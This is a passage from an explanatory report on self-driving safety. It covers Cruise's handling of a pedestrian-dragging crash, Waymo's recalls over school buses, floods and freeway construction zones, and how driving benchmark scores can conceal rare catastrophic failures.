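Cruise employees soon knew that the car had dragged the woman, so the car's sensors were not the reason the company failed to tell regulators. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer reported in an internal chat channel that the car had driven on after its first stop, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew by that morning, according to Quinn Emanuel. Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the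 car had stopped immediately after the impact.

Cruise met NHTSA and California's DMV the same day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The video froze or went blank because of an engineer's home internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. They knew it was important, since notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". City police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video without interruption, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

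NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not receive it until 13 October. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency's order requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal prepared both reports with little supervision. Cruise first included the dragging in its 30-day report, after the DMV had suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

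Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which a company planning to hide the dragging would probably not have done. This makes a coordinated plan on 3 October unlikely, but it is a weaker defence of Cruise's conduct in the following days, when the company had reason to doubt that the DMV had seen the dragging and did not raise it. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators, and could not determine which video the DMV had seen.

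Koopman argues that this lack of openness, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the Justice Department was among the agencies investigating by January 2024. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

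## Waymo's recalls: situations that are rare per mile but routine for a large fleet

Kyle Vogt called the Cruise crash an "edge case", the industry's usual term for a situation that a driving system rarely encounters and may not be ready for. In a typical definition, Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that an edge case is an odd situation that is unlikely to come up in regular driving but that the car still has to manage safely. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball.

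Waymo's driverless cars have covered a very large distance and its recall reports describe what went wrong, so its record is a good test of the term. Few of the situations in those reports are as unusual as an encounter with a disco ball.

### Rare for one driver, weekly for a fleet

How often an event turns up depends on how much driving there is. If it happens $r$ times per million miles and a fleet drives $M$ million miles a week, the expected number of events per week is

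$$E = r \times M$$

In October 2025 Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The table compares that fleet with a fleet five times as large and with a person who drives 12,000 miles a year.

| Events per million miles | One person | 2 million miles a week | 10 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One in 8 years | 20 a week | 100 a week |
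| 1 | One in 83 years | 2 a week | 10 a week |
| 0.1 | One in 833 years | One in 5 weeks | 1 a week |
| 0.01 | One in 8,333 years | About one a year | One in 10 weeks |

At one event per million miles, most people would never experience it, but Waymo's fleet would have about 100 a year.

A failure rate can also look low per mile but be high per encounter. Suppose the fleet drives two million miles a week, meets 2,000 stopped school buses, and illegally passes two of them. That is one failure per million miles, which sounds very rare, but also one per thousand buses, which sounds much worse to a parent. People who call such a failure an edge case tend to confuse a rare failure in an ordinary situation with a rare situation.

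### Six recalls

Waymo issued six recalls between February 2024 and June 2026. None of them followed a reported injury.

| Recall | Situation | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup truck under tow at an odd angle | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024 | Utility pole in an alley | Low estimate of the harm from hitting the pole; road edge missing from the map | 672 | Software and map update |
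| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Risk of hitting them | 1,212 | Software update of November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | Car drove on while the bus's signals were still active | 3,067 | Software update of November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | Car slowed but might not stop | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Closed freeway construction zones | Car did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes |

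The rising vehicle counts mostly reflect a growing fleet, so they are a poor measure of how serious each defect was.

The towed pickup is the best candidate for a true edge case. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software mispredicted where the pickup would go because the two trucks faced different directions.

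The next two recalls involved much more familiar objects. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The second recall concerned gates and chains. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Waymo had reduced the risk of hitting them through an update about six months before it filed the recall.

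### School buses: how the defect arose

School buses stop for children every school day. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Tech Brew therefore lists Waymo's trouble with school buses among the problems too common to be edge cases.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after an Atlanta television station aired a video from 22 September. A Waymo car had approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted, then driven around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to students who were getting off. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said in its defence that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the bus's lights and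 stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

The Atlanta video prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its own bus cameras. No bus driver had reported the problem, according to a district police officer quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours children travel to and from school.

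Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as school buses. A new release, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

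The priority features had not caused this behaviour before, so the defect came from combining them with the new prediction method. The prediction method is probably learned and the priority features sound more like hand-written rules, but the recall report doesn't confirm either. Some of Uber's rules in Tempe were likewise harmless with some predictions and dangerous with others. Waymo's remedy was to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

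Waymo found much of this itself. Its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on 22 September and then drove on, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo called the recall voluntary, but regulators were already pressing the company. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct one eight days after that email.

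The cause Waymo identified can't explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes six cases, the first in May, and Austin's cases began in the first week of classes in August. The earliest cases came before most cars had the new release.

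### Violations after the update

On 5 November Waymo wrote to Austin's school district that software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations after that letter and concluded that the updates weren't working. That was reasonable, but the five cases are weak evidence about the updates because Waymo installed them gradually between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so some or all of the cars in those five cases may not have received the updates yet.

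Later violations are stronger evidence that the update did not end the problem, though it apparently reduced it. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo*. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. That was an increase of four in about nine weeks, which included the winter holidays.

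One of those later cases had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

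The car initially made the right decision, unlike the five human drivers who also passed that bus, but the helper's answer then let it proceed. Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

Waymo declined to suspend service during school travel hours. The company said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, or roughly 195 a week over about 36 school weeks. Waymo's 1.5 a week before the update was less than 1% of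 that total. This was better than average if Waymo's cars made up more than 1% of the traffic that met stopped buses, but much worse if they made up only 0.1%. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each of its cars had met, which would settle the comparison.

### Why a fix can pass its tests and still fail

Waymo reported that it had validated the November update before installing it. An account in the Oregon Legislature's records also describes a four-hour test in a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and a school transport official supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The official said that, unfortunately, Waymo "had another two or three violations" after the test.

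A short test can miss a failure simply because the failure is infrequent. If a car wrongly passes one bus in a thousand, the chance that it makes no mistake in 100 test approaches is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

A car with no fix would therefore pass that test nine times out of ten. Engineers can make the test more likely to catch an unfixed fault by recreating the exact conditions of earlier failures, as Waymo presumably did. They can then tell whether the known cases are fixed, but they learn little about failures with other causes.

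A Waymo car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, so even a perfect fix for one cause would leave the violations that have other causes. In the cases that Waymo traced, the software treated the car as obstructing the bus. In Atlanta, by Waymo's account, the bus's signals were not visible from the side street. On 12 January, a remote helper gave the car a wrong answer. Parking-lot runs with seven kinds of bus test whether the car recognises different buses, but they may not include a side street, other drivers passing the bus or a remote helper in a hurry.

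In Koopman's terms, a company that counts all bus violations as one kind of surprise will think one fix has solved the problem.

### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo's school bus remedy, as it had on Tesla's Autopilot remedy in 2024. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

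That statement is hard to reconcile with the early counts. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 cases by the time Waymo finished the update, and Austin reported only four more by late January. Either many more cases followed, or NHTSA counted a different set of incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement, though not proof, since someone has to review the camera footage and schools close in summer. There were roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November, and at the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30. Most plausibly, the November 2025 remedy was inadequate and later changes worked considerably better. EcoloAuto's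 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* adds that Waymo wants to keep discussing how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. This matters because a recall report describes one remedy at one date.

### Flooded roads: the car detected the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into a creek.

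The software therefore detected the water but responded with too little caution. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, and a car that stopped for every wet patch would block traffic whenever it rained. But the surface doesn't show how deep the water is, and a wrong guess has far worse consequences in a flood. Uber's software and the Alpamayo model also detected a hazard but did not respond to it properly, although for different reasons.

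Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the car responded to water. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy.

The restrictions failed within weeks. On 20 May an empty car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. A passenger in another car told a local station that her car hit a pool of water without slowing as much as she expected, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo said the water rose faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts, according to EVWire. That may well be true, but it also shows the weakness of the interim remedy, which depended on knowing about a flood in advance. When the warning came late, the car had to rely on its own response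 to floodwater, which Waymo had not yet fixed.

Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already stopped in San Antonio in late April. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* said that "the software patch didn't work". This is a fair criticism of the result, but the recall report describes limits on where and when the cars drove, not a change to how they respond to water.

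### Freeway construction zones

The June 2026 recall also followed a first remedy that proved too narrow. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which a car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. The construction was planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about the closures beforehand.

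Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars already on the freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and a system that had learned about closed ramps could still make either mistake.

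The company stopped freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. With the update, cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they may be in one. The recall report mentions no collisions or injuries. However, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a couple's account of a ride in which their car sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

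The problem apparently came back. In late November, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had issued another recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and had again taken its cars off freeways because it had no final fix. Hale writes for a small technology site, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, the June update did not cover enough of the ways a lane can be closed.

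### When many cars fail together

Seven cars made the same mistake on one day. Waymo described 13 entries over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or about 0.34 a day. If cars failed independently at that rate, the chance of seven or more entries on any given day would be less than one in 10 million.

The failures were correlated because all the cars run the same software and may meet the same obstacle. A confusing row of cones may mislead only a few human drivers, but if it misleads one robotaxi, it is likely to mislead the next. In an early example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in 2023. The average failure rate per mile is therefore a poor guide to how many failures could happen on the worst day.

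On 20 December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed thousands of dark signals that day without trouble. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before proceeding, and the outage produced so many requests at once that answers came late. Waymo paused its service and later said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could cross more decisively.

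Remote assistance can fall behind quickly. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars normally sends five requests for help a minute, and 20 helpers, each taking 30 seconds per request, can answer 40 a minute. No car has to wait. If a power outage then leads a quarter of the cars to request help within the same minute, 200 requests arrive and the last car waits five minutes. By then it may be blocking an intersection, which can lead other cars to request help.

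A car and a helper can easily handle one dark traffic light. The outage became serious because many cars needed help at once and the helpers had limited capacity. This weakens the case for having cars stop and call for help whenever something surprises them, since that works only if they don't all need help at the same time.

Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo can change how its whole fleet drives quickly, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo could take all its cars off the freeway a day after the Bay Area incidents, and it can install a good fix on every car within weeks.

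### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

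Waymo presents the crash as evidence that its system works. The company said in a statement, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, how the software should behave near schools at drop-off time, whether the car kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB is also investigating.

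Both sides can be right, because a car can brake superbly after approaching too fast. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a small change in the approach matters a great deal. Suppose the car had braked just as hard over the same distance. It would have stopped before reaching the child if its initial speed had been at most

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ miles per hour}$$

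The car might have avoided the impact if it had been going about one mile per hour slower, assuming constant braking and a child who appeared at the same distance ahead. The details of the real crash could change this result. Waymo's comparison starts from the moment the child appeared and presumably takes the car's speed at that moment as given. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have been going slower, although at any speed a child could run out too late for any driver to stop.

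A child running out between parked cars outside a school is among the most predictable hazards in driving, even though nobody could have predicted that this child would run out at that moment. As of late November 2026, neither agency appears to have published a conclusion on whether the car allowed for that hazard.

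## What driving benchmarks measure and what they miss

Waymo tested its school bus update before installing it, and its cars still passed stopped buses afterwards. Most published research on learned driving relies on benchmarks, which are less like real driving than Waymo's tests were. A benchmark is a fixed set of scenes or routes with a scoring rule, so that teams can compare their models. The rule sets how many points a model loses for each mistake, and it may deduct as many for a harmless mistake as for a deadly one.

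### Average precision and the miss that matters

The standard score for an object detector is average precision (AP), the measure behind the fog and snow results described earlier. Scoring software sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and compares them with boxes that people drew. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object closely enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. If $P_k$ is the share of correct boxes among the $k$ most confident ones and $N$ is the number of real objects, then in its simplest form

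$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{box } k \text{ is correct}} P_k$$

Suppose a scene contains five pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes, of which only the third is wrong. At the four correct boxes $P_k$ is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so AP is 3.55/5, or 0.71. The fifth pedestrian has no box and adds nothing to the sum. AP is 0.71 whether that person is on the pavement 80 metres away or stepping off the kerb 15 metres ahead, so two detectors can have the same AP even though only one of them would let the car hit somebody.

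AP also doesn't measure how misses are spread over time. If ten pedestrians are in view for 100 frames, one detector might miss each of them in every tenth frame, while another misses only one of them, but in all 100 frames. With no false alarms, both have an AP of 0.90. A tracker can bridge single-frame gaps, but it can't follow a person the detector never found.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that scoring components separately has been very useful for modular systems but doesn't apply to end-to-end models. Researchers therefore needed another way to score those models.

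### Distance from a recorded driver

The cheapest way to score a planner is an open-loop test, which compares its output with a recorded human drive without letting that output change what happens next. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE). If the planner puts the car at position $\hat{p}_t$ at time step $t$ and the human driver was at $p_t$, then over $T$ steps

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

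Average displacement error (ADE) measures how far a planned trajectory is from the human driver's, but not in which direction. A plan that stays one metre behind the human driver and a plan that runs one metre to the left both have an ADE of one metre, even if there is a cyclist on the left. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched a library of about 16,000 trajectories for ones that stayed close to the human path but failed an automatic safety check. For 85.8% of their training samples, they found at least one such trajectory with an ADE between 0.3 and 1 metre. A large ADE can also be harmless, for example when the planner waits two seconds longer than the human did before passing a parked lorry.

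A more basic problem is that an open-loop test does not measure whether a planner can recover from its own errors, because it resets the car to the human driver's recorded position at every frame. A planner that would have drifted towards the kerb gets a small penalty, then starts again from the middle of the lane.

### How imitation errors compound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the standard result on this problem in 2010. Suppose a model makes $T$ decisions in a row and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations like those in the expert's recordings. In an open-loop test, which always returns the car to the expert's path, the model would make $\varepsilon T$ errors on average.

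When the model drives, its first error may take it into a situation that the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too, so an error at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$ points. The expected cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the length of the drive. Take a model that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000. Over one minute, the open-loop cost is 0.06 and the worst case is 18. Over two minutes, the open-loop cost doubles to 0.12 but the worst case quadruples to 72.

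This is an upper bound, and a real planner may do far better. If the model always returns to the right path within $k$ steps, the expected cost is at most $\varepsilon k T$, which grows only linearly with the length of the drive. With $k$ = 10, the expected cost of a one-minute drive is at most 0.6. The model's ability to recover therefore matters as much as its error rate, but an open-loop test measures only the error rate.

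### Offline scores against actual driving

Codevilla and colleagues tested how well offline scores predict driving performance. They trained a varied set of models to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team recorded 80 hours of simulated driving and disturbed the car in 10% of it so that the data would include recoveries. They then measured each model's steering error on recordings and let it drive 25 trips, both in the training town and in a new town with new weather.

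Prediction error was only weakly correlated with how well a model drove. Models with identical prediction error could differ greatly in driving quality. The correlation was weakest for the most common test at the time, which used images from a forward-facing camera recorded during an expert's drive.

The timing of errors explains part of the gap. Suppose one model alternates between steering 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right, while another always steers 1 degree too far left. Their mean squared errors are equal, but over ten steps the first model's errors add up to zero and the second's to 10 degrees, so the second car leaves the road while the first only wobbles. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried measures that add up errors over time or weight them by speed, and reported that their proposed measures correlated more than 60% better with driving performance than mean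 squared error did. Recordings from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the side also helped, presumably because they resemble the view from a car that has started to veer off.

These models only steered. An automated expert that knew every vehicle's exact position controlled the throttle and brakes, so the experiment couldn't measure the models' failures to brake. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also criticises the experiment for using only CARLA's simplest towns and manoeuvres. The exact correlations may not hold in other settings, but the experiment still shows that low offline error doesn't guarantee good driving.

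Five years later, two papers found a similar weakness in tests on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives that many end-to-end projects used for open-loop scores. For *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), a team at Baidu built a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its average distance from the human driver's path was about 20% lower than that of planners that used such data. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also found that the car's own motion dominated the results. It attributed this partly to the dataset being unbalanced, which makes that motion an easy shortcut for predicting the path.

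A planner without cameras can have a lower average error than one with them, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the car should carry on in 95 of 100 scenes and stop in the other five. A planner that only extends the current motion is off by 0.3 metres in each of the 95 scenes and by 10 metres in each of the five, for an average of 0.79 metres. A planner that uses cameras and is off by 0.9 metres in every scene scores worse, although it is the only one that stops. The Baidu team found that planners with cameras had better collision rates, so which kind of planner looked best depended on the measure. Alpamayo's failure to brake for obstacles, described earlier, probably comes from the same shortcut of extending the current motion.

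Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested planners on nuPlan, which pairs 1,300 hours of real driving data with a simulator. In closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change where it goes next, a rule-based planner more than 20 years old, the Intelligent Driver Model, beat every leading learned planner they tried. It sets the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Dauner and colleagues noted that most papers on learned planners had compared them only with other learned planners. Their own planner, which combined rules with a learned model, beat 24 other entries to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

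nuPlan gives planners the positions of surrounding objects, so the result concerns planning and not perception. Rules of this kind do much worse when a test rewards agreement with labels. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, tested planners on 574 scenes in which the planner had to choose the labelled manoeuvre, such as "keep straight and slow down". A planner based on the same old rule did so in 58.36% of scenes, and their learned planner in 80.14%. The two tests use different scenes, but the reversal fits the finding of Dauner and colleagues that open-loop and closed-loop scores are misaligned.

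### How the main benchmarks score a drive

| Benchmark | Material | Score | Do the planner's actions change what it meets next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes planning tests | Recorded drives | Distance from the human path, collision rate | No |
| nuPlan | Recorded traffic with a simulator | Composite of safety, progress and comfort in closed-loop mode | Yes in closed-loop mode |
| NAVSIM | Selected moments from recorded drives | Safety checks times a weighted average | No in version 1, partly in version 2's hard set |
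| WOD-E2E | Rare situations from Waymo's drives | Human ratings of trajectories, ADE | No |
| Bench2Drive | Short routes in CARLA | Driving score, success rate | Yes |
| Fail2Drive | Paired short routes in CARLA | Driving score, success rate | Yes |

Because CARLA's cameras, traffic and physics all respond to the car, tests in it are fully closed-loop. The driving score of a route is the share of the route that the car completes, $R$, multiplied by a penalty factor $p_i$ below 1 for each infraction:

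$$\text{DS} = R\prod_i p_i$$

The success rate is stricter and counts only the routes that the car completes cleanly.

NAVSIM takes a middle position between open and closed loop. The planner sees one moment and produces a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. For each scene,

$$\text{score} = \Bigl(\prod_{m\in\text{penalties}} S_m\Bigr)\cdot\frac{\sum_{m\in\text{averaged}} w_m S_m}{\sum_{m\in\text{averaged}} w_m}$$

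The penalties cover at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area. Version 2 adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. If any of these terms is zero, the whole score is zero. The averaged terms include progress, comfort and time to collision, each with a weight $w_m$.

Researchers use the term "closed-loop" loosely for this procedure. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls its NAVSIM results closed-loop metrics because a simulator carries out the plan. But the planner never observes the consequences or makes a second decision, so the test can't measure recovery. The hard set in NAVSIM version 2, navhard, partly addresses this by adding a second stage in which the planner starts from follow-up scenes with reactive traffic, but the benchmark's developers generated those scenes in advance.

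Waymo built the WOD-E2E benchmark from situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. People rated sample trajectories for each scene, and a planner's Rater Feedback Score depends on those ratings. Unlike a comparison with a single recorded driver, this score allows for more than one good trajectory. However, the benchmark only scores the trajectories a planner proposes, without having the planner drive them.

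### High averages and scenes that score zero

In 2026 the best planners score above 90 out of 100 on NAVSIM's ordinary test set. Li and colleagues report 92.8 on version 1. On version 2, Zhang and colleagues report 93.3 for their planner, NegWAM, compared with 97.9 for the recorded human drivers. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues argue that scores on such benchmarks are saturated, meaning they cluster near or even above the reported human level and no longer separate planners well.

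NegWAM's overall score is within five points of the human drivers' score, but the gap understates the difference in safety because the two lost points for different things. The human drivers had perfect marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying in the drivable area, and lost their 2.1 points on other terms, such as comfort. NegWAM scored 98.1 for avoiding collisions, so its plans led to at-fault collisions in roughly 2% of scenes.

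*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) counts the scenes in which a planner scores zero on NAVSIM version 1. It treats each as a catastrophic failure, in which the car hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area, or goes in a very different direction from the one intended. DiffusionDrive, a leading planner from 2025, averaged 88.1 and scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes. Adding training penalties for unsafe plans and a safety check that picks among alternative plans raised the average to 90.3 and cut the number of zero-score scenes to 340.

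If a share $z$ of scenes score zero and the rest average $q$, the overall average is

$$\bar{S} = (1-z)\,q$$

DiffusionDrive has a $z$ of 5.4%, which gives a $q$ of 93.1. DriveSafer has a $z$ of 2.8%, which gives a $q$ of 92.9. The gain of 2.2 points thus came entirely from avoiding catastrophes, and the remaining scenes were on average very slightly worse, neither of which can be seen from the two overall averages alone.

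The average can just as well rise while catastrophes become more common. Here is a hypothetical update to a planner, tested on 1,000 scenes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that score zero | 50 | 65 |
| Average of the other scenes | 92 | 96 |
| Overall average | 87.4 | 89.8 |

The update makes ordinary driving smoother and produces 30% more catastrophic plans, yet the planner moves up the leaderboard.

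Milder versions of this happen in real results. NegWAM is a further-trained version of a planner called DriveWAM. On NAVSIM version 2's ordinary set, the extra training raised the overall score from 92.2 to 93.3 but lowered the collision term from 98.4 to 98.1. The cars left the drivable area less often, which more than made up for it. A difference of 0.3 points could be noise, but the same comparison on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera views, shows a much clearer split:

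| HUGSIM score | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM | 64.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 27.2 |
| NegWAM | 81.7 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 30.6 |

All of the improvement is on easy scenes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they call the result on hard scenes "nearly unchanged" when it fell by about an eighth.

Scores no longer look saturated on harder scenes. DiffusionDrive scores 88.1 on version 1, 84.5 on version 2's ordinary set and 24.2 on navhard. NegWAM drops from 93.3 to 40.4. The best learned system that Zhang and colleagues list, a planner with a separate model that scores its candidate plans, gets 55.5. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from the 2023 work of Dauner and colleagues, gets 56.6. The comparison favors PDM-Closed because it receives the true positions of objects, while NegWAM has a single camera.

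### Altered routes and long-tail scenes

A high score in CARLA may come partly from memorization, since the usual benchmarks reuse the objects and situations that the models trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA situation and the other an altered version. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a construction cone stands in the next lane, where it shouldn't affect the car.

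Seven learned planners completed 22.8% fewer routes on average when the situation was altered. The table includes the four strongest, a rule-based expert, and TransFuser v6, a newer planner that Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues tested on the same routes in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026).

| Planner | Bench2Drive driving score | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on altered routes (%) |
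|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| TransFuser v6 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The rule-based expert shows that a car can complete the altered routes. This does not show that rules generalise better than learned systems, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new situations, and the expert reads exact positions from the simulator. PlanT 2.0 also receives exact positions and still lost almost a third of its success rate, so better perception alone would not have solved the problem.

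Scores fell most in situations that required unfamiliar behaviour. When lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the right action was to stop and wait. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in one such scene but planned to continue at full speed. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest of the original seven planners all fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. The printed wall is unrealistic, but a picture shouldn't affect the lidar that TransFuser++ uses.

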